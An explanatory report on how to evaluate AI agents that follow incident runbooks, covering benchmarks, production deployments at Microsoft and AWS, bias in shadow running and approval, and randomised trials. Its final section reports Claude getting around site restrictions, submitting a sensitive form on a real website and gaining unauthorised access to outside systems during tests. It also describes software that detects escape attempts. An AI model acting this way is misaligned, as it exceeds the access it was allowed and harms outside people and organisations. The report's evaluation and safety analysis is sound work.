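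Limits on time or tokens can make an agent look worse than it would be in normal use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which performance kept improving up to 50 million tokens. Run logs would show whether an agent misunderstood the runbook or reached its limit. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers sort failures into types, report how common each is, and discuss what a non-random sample means for their conclusions.

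Results for each incident are more useful than averages. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, scores on individual questions changed by 6.8 percentage points on average, but gains and losses cancelled out, so the average score changed by 0.7 points. Companies usually can't publish their runbooks, but they could release an anonymised table of each incident's stratum, severity and result, or let an outside auditor see the originals.

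The report should also state which part of a system each piece of evidence covers. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence separately for each component, so running a data collector in production doesn't raise the grade of a diagnosis component that researchers tested only on past incidents.

### Public benchmarks, local tests or narrower claims?

Evaluators disagree more about where to focus their effort than about these principles. There is a reasonable case for building shared public benchmarks, for testing agents locally on each organisation's own runbooks, and for limiting claims to frequent procedures.

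Public benchmarks let everyone compare agents on the same tasks and spread the cost over many users. They also let outsiders find mistakes, as Schabert and Peters did with SOP-Bench's barcode tool. A small company with 30 runbooks could never build a test as large as a public benchmark. But companies rarely release their real procedures, so public benchmarks tend to use rewritten or invented ones with simulated tools. Developers can also tune their agents to a public benchmark, and models may have seen its answers in training. Its mix of tasks won't match any particular company's, and reweighting the results can't make up for types of runbook it leaves out.

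A local test uses the company's own guides, tools and engineers, so it needs fewer assumptions. Its main drawback is the staff time it takes. At four hours per runbook, preparing 120 would take one engineer 480 hours, or twelve working weeks. Many companies have too few past incidents for their rare runbooks. Outsiders can't easily check or compare the results, and a team that has already bought an agent may be tempted to grade it generously. When the model changes, the company has to run the agent again, though Reynolds notes it can often reuse the cases and scoring rules.

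A company that tests an agent on its own incidents has direct evidence about its own work and no longer needs the public benchmark to decide about that agent. Reynolds calls this replacement. A good local result doesn't show that benchmark scores predict local success. To find that out, the company would have to test several agents on both the benchmark and its own incidents. Running one agent on hundreds of local incidents isn't enough, because that agent has only one benchmark score.

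Restricting the claim to the runbooks tested is the easiest option, and the most frequently used ones may account for most of the work. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators should require explicit limits of this kind on tasks, tools and model versions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a study should state what further evidence would justify extending its findings. However, the agent remains untested on rare runbooks, including some for the worst outages. People also tend to repeat the result without the restriction.

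A restriction on which guides the agent may use works only if a computer or an engineer can apply it when an incident arrives. "Frequent, well-written guides" is too vague. A better rule would admit guides that engineers have used at least ten times in the past four months, that rely only on four named data sources, and that someone has revised since the last major release. The company should set the rule before the test, because a rule drawn afterwards around the successful cases would guarantee a good score. Software should then stop the agent from starting on any other guide.

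Of the three claims, StepFly's published results support only the restricted one. A company that wants to go further could use public benchmarks to choose two or three agents, and have its own engineers test them on the untested runbooks with the largest share of incidents or severity. In the invented example, testing the guides that cover another 20% of incidents narrows the range from 30 points to 10.

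## What can live operation show that a test cannot?

An agent in production works on whatever incidents arrive, including kinds that no evaluator would have thought to sample. Live operation can therefore show how the agent handles the specialised, dependent and rarely used runbooks that tests tend to leave out. But the engineers involved are trying to restore a service, so their records often don't show whether the agent was right.

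### StepFly in production

The StepFly prototype that Mao and colleagues run at Microsoft serves many more teams than their test covered. More than 170 monitors (programs that watch a service and raise alerts) from over 70 teams trigger it hundreds of times a week, whereas even the wider study of 92 guides covered only nine teams.

The prototype also has to find the right guide, whereas the test supplied it. It can therefore run into wrong guides, failed queries and incidents that no guide explains.

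Mao and colleagues report that the prototype reduced the median time to mitigate an incident by about 34%. They give no success rate for the live runs, either overall or by type of guide. The number of monitors doesn't show how many guides the prototype used, since several monitors can lead to the same guide. The prototype might have used a guide that depends on a supplier's system often, or not at all.

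They also don't state what they compared to get the 34%. Each likely comparison has its own weakness.

| Possible comparison | What else could explain the fall |
|---|---|
| The same teams before and after | Other improvements, or a run of easier incidents |
| Incidents with and without StepFly in the same months | Incidents that have a guide are more familiar |
| Teams that use StepFly and teams that don't | Early users may have simpler services or better guides |

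The second explanation could be large, since An and colleagues found that Microsoft's engineers were already much faster when there was a guide.

Even if the prototype caused the whole fall, it may not have done so by following guides well. The engineers in Jiang and colleagues' study spent a similar share of their time finding the guide, so an agent that did nothing but find it immediately might save nearly as much time.

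A median can also fall while difficult incidents take longer. Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 incidents are routine and take 50 minutes each, while the other 40 take five hours each. With an agent, the routine ones take 33 minutes, but the difficult ones take six hours because engineers lose time on wrong suggestions. The median falls by 34%, but the average rises from 150 minutes to about 164.

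### Seventeen weeks at Amazon Web Services

D'Antonio and Xie published much more detail about a smaller deployment. Their agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, handled 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks for one team that runs a data reporting service. When a ticket arrived, the agent searched the team's runbooks, consulted logs and other tools if necessary, and posted its findings, typically within 36 seconds. The eight engineers who took turns on call made all the decisions.

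In the second phase, which began after eight weeks, another agent compared the first agent's advice on each closed ticket with what had resolved it, and suggested changes to the runbook.

Most tickets came from automatic alarms. The table shows the average number of days that these took to resolve, with times rounded down.

| Week of phase | Phase 1 tickets | Phase 1 days | Phase 2 tickets | Phase 2 days |
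|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.71 | 18 | 4.72 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.80 | 9 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 11 | 12.91 | 11 | 5.27 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.50 | 20 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.67 | 11 | 4.36 |
| 6 | 14 | 1.57 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 14 | 2.36 | 26 | 8.81 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.67 | 11 | 8.00 |
| 9 | | | 9 | 3.33 |

D'Antonio and Xie take the fall after week 3 as a sign that the agent helped. But week 3 was the worst of the 17 weeks, so lower figures would probably have followed anyway. From one phase to the next, the average over the whole phase rose from 4.2 to 4.7 days for alarm tickets and from 7.8 to about 9.6 days for customers' tickets.

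This rise isn't good evidence against the agent either. Tickets from week 7 account for more than a third of the total days that alarm tickets stayed open in the second phase. One incident can also set off several alarms, and the researchers kept the duplicates because they couldn't identify them reliably, so the 232 tickets may represent far fewer incidents.

A standard formula shows how long a simple comparison would take with results this noisy. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of weeks needed both with and without the agent is

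n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the weekly averages, and d is the fall the team wants to detect. The 17 weekly averages have a mean of 4.53 days and a standard deviation of 3.17. To detect a fall of 34%, or 1.54 days, the team would need about 66 weeks without the agent and 66 with it.

The study's tables begin when the agent did, so they include no weeks without it. The team also changed the agent's tools, from simple functions in the first phase to agents with their own instructions later. Meanwhile, the runbooks and design documents grew by a third, to about 82,000 words. Even a clear fall in resolution time could have come from the new tools, the longer documents, the engineers' growing experience or a run of easy incidents.

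Resolution time is also a poor measure of what this agent does. If it saved an engineer 20 minutes of reading logs on a ticket that stayed open for four days, the resolution time would barely change. D'Antonio and Xie say they would have preferred to measure time to diagnosis, but their ticketing system didn't record it.

Surprisingly, the engineers edited the runbooks less often after the second agent began suggesting edits. They made 28 edits in the first phase and 21 in the second, and the rate fell from 36 per 100 tickets to 14. These counts come from the weekly tables, which add up to 49 edits over the 17 weeks, although the discussion gives a total of 28. The engineers may have filled the obvious gaps first, and they had twice as many tickets in the second phase. Still, the study provides no evidence that suggestions alone make a busy team update its runbooks more often.

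### Problems that only real incidents reveal

Both deployments are weak evidence about success rates, but live operation is good for discovering faults that nobody thought to plant. At Amazon, one incident came from an internal software library that no runbook mentioned. The agent found a loosely related runbook about dependencies, which didn't help, and the engineer solved the problem by intuition. In another case, a reviewer caught the agent's mistake when it proposed a runbook step to check a log file that didn't exist for that service.

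In Google's podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, engineers explain that their monitoring tools reported times in different time zones, which experienced staff knew but the agent didn't. In an investigation like the one in Microsoft's availability guide, this mismatch could make the agent compare two services' figures from different hours. The engineers fixed it by converting every tool's output to one time zone.

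Some problems appear only over time. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because the agent can treat its mistakes as evidence and repeat them. A test that starts afresh with every incident would not show this problem.

A few anecdotes can't show how common such problems are, but evaluators can turn each one into a test case and measure how often agents fail on it.

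### From shadow running to autonomous action

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 operations systems built on language models. Fourteen only advise, six choose their own queries but change nothing, and two can change a service by themselves. Researchers had tested one of those two with 20 on-call engineers on five incidents, and the other only on test systems.

Twelve of the 22 have evidence from deployments or user studies. By the survey's standard, this evidence establishes that people use a system but not that results improved. None has a controlled comparison in production that measured both recovery and harm. The only such result in the wider literature the survey reviewed comes from Narya, an earlier system that predicts virtual machine failures and chooses from a short list of preventive actions. Its evaluation covered fifteen months.

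Some deployment evidence also covers only part of a system. Bilal and colleagues note that RCACopilot, a diagnosis system, has had its data collector in production longer than its language model.

A company can collect live evidence in four stages, each riskier than the last.

| Stage | What evaluators learn | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, with the agent's conclusion hidden from the engineer | How often the two agree on each type of runbook | The engineer may be wrong |
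| Read-only diagnosis, with the conclusion shown | Whether the advice saves time | Engineers may accept it unchecked, or use it only for easy incidents |
| Actions that an engineer approves | Whether the agent's actions work on real systems | Nobody sees what rejected actions would have done |
| Limited autonomous action | What happens when nobody checks first | The company allows only its safest actions |

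Shadow running depends on knowing what the engineer did. Google's engineers estimate that they have no good record of this for 99% of incidents. The company writes detailed reviews of large incidents, so the cases it can score are not typical. Logs may also disappear after 20 or 30 days. Evaluators therefore need to save the evidence during the incident and ask the engineer to record the final action. They should also note the time of each change, because an agent that queries the service after a rollback may find nothing wrong.

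Hiding the agent's conclusion from engineers matters because it can sway them. Suppose an engineer working alone is right 80% of the time and the agent 70%, their errors are independent, and their wrong answers never match. They will agree on 56% of incidents. If the engineer sees the agent's answer and accepts it unchecked half the time, agreement rises to 78% although the agent is no better, and the engineer's accuracy falls to 75%. At Google, the agent often finishes the common checks in the three or four minutes before the engineer reaches a desk. This is useful, but the engineer's later agreement is then weak evidence that the agent was right.

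Engineers can also distort the results by choosing when to consult the agent. If it is right on 90% of easy incidents and 50% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, its true success rate is 70%. But if engineers consult it on 80% of the easy incidents and 20% of the hard ones, it will be right in 82% of the cases where they use it. Evaluators can avoid this by running the agent on every incident and scoring every conclusion, whether or not anybody read it.

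Approval creates a similar problem. If an agent proposes 100 actions and 80 are right, an engineer might reject 16 of the wrong ones and 4 of the right ones. Then 76 of the 80 approved actions are right, a success rate of 95%. If a manager removed the approval step because of this figure, the success rate would fall to 80%. The company should have a second engineer review a sample of both approved and rejected proposals.

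None of the 22 systems in the audit was evaluated at this third stage, although asking for approval is common in practice. Google's agents, for example, need a person's approval before they change production systems.

Autonomous action should start with changes that the company can easily reverse, such as adding a server. A good record on these would be weak evidence that the agent can safely move customers to another data centre. The company also needs a rule for switching the agent off. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* suggests returning to manual procedures if, for example, the agent's error rate exceeds 50% for 15 minutes. This would catch a crash or an outage, but an agent that restarts the wrong server may report no error. The company should therefore also switch the agent off if the service itself remains unhealthy, for example if availability hasn't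 recovered ten minutes after the agent acted.

The same guidance recommends that engineers talk through the manual procedures every quarter and carry them out in full twice a year. Such practice is also useful because, according to Google's Haria, engineers learn from outages and will learn less if an agent handles them alone. A deployment that looks successful after three months could therefore leave the team less able to cope with the incidents the agent can't solve.

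### Randomising by incident

The best way to measure an agent's effect is to have it investigate every incident, then have software randomly decide whether the engineer sees the result. The two groups of incidents then have the same mix of easy and hard cases, apart from chance differences. Changes to the model or tools affect both groups, so they don't favour either one.

Several details can spoil the comparison:

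- Alarms from the same incident need the same assignment. Otherwise the engineer could read the agent's findings on one ticket and use them on another.
- Evaluators should compare the groups as assigned, even if some engineers ignore the advice. Leaving those cases out would bring back the problem of engineers choosing the easy incidents.
- The agent shouldn't edit the runbooks during the trial, because both groups use them. To measure the effect of edits, the company could randomise whole runbooks instead.
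- The main results should include wrong transfers, harmful changes and repeat incidents as well as time.

Randomising by incident can also be much faster than comparing long periods. Resolution times are usually skewed by a few very long cases, so it helps to analyse their logarithms. Suppose the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.2, so that about two thirds of incidents take between 0.3 and 3.3 times the typical time. By the formula above, detecting a 34% fall would then require 131 incidents per group, or 262 in total. This would take about 19 weeks at the Amazon team's rate, but less than a week in a deployment with 300 incidents a week.

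Live operation is still slow to produce enough cases of rare runbook types. If one type accounts for 2% of incidents, collecting 262 cases of it takes 13,100 incidents. That would take 44 weeks at 300 incidents a week, and more than 18 years for the Amazon team. Giving a rare type more weight in the overall result doesn't create more cases, so a small company would still need simulations or planted faults.

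A company may reasonably decide not to withhold the agent's advice during its worst outages. It can exclude those outages from the trial, but then the trial won't show how the agent affects them.

### Why tests rarely include live external systems

A step that contacts a supplier is hard to test realistically because other people use the supplier's system. A practice request may take up the supplier's staff time or move real money. Evaluators also can't reset the system between runs or make it fail on demand.

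The agent may also do things the evaluators never intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

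Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes more serious cases, from a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. These runs tested hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often an agent would misbehave while following a runbook. The submitted form is closer to runbook work, since runbooks often tell an agent to open a ticket with a supplier.

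Evaluators can't assume that a test is isolated from outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to such systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the real internet.

Safeguards reduce the danger but make the results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In a runbook test, evaluators should count runs that end this way as failures and report their number separately.

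A practical compromise is to let the agent read from the supplier's live system but send its changes to a copy. The agent then sees real delays and data, and no test payments reach anyone. After the procedure's first change, however, the two systems no longer match. If the agent creates a ticket in the copy and then looks for it in the live system, it will find nothing and may create another. Evaluators therefore have to send the agent's later reads to the copy as well. Before relying on the copy's replies, they can send the same read-only requests to both systems for a few weeks and see how often the replies differ.
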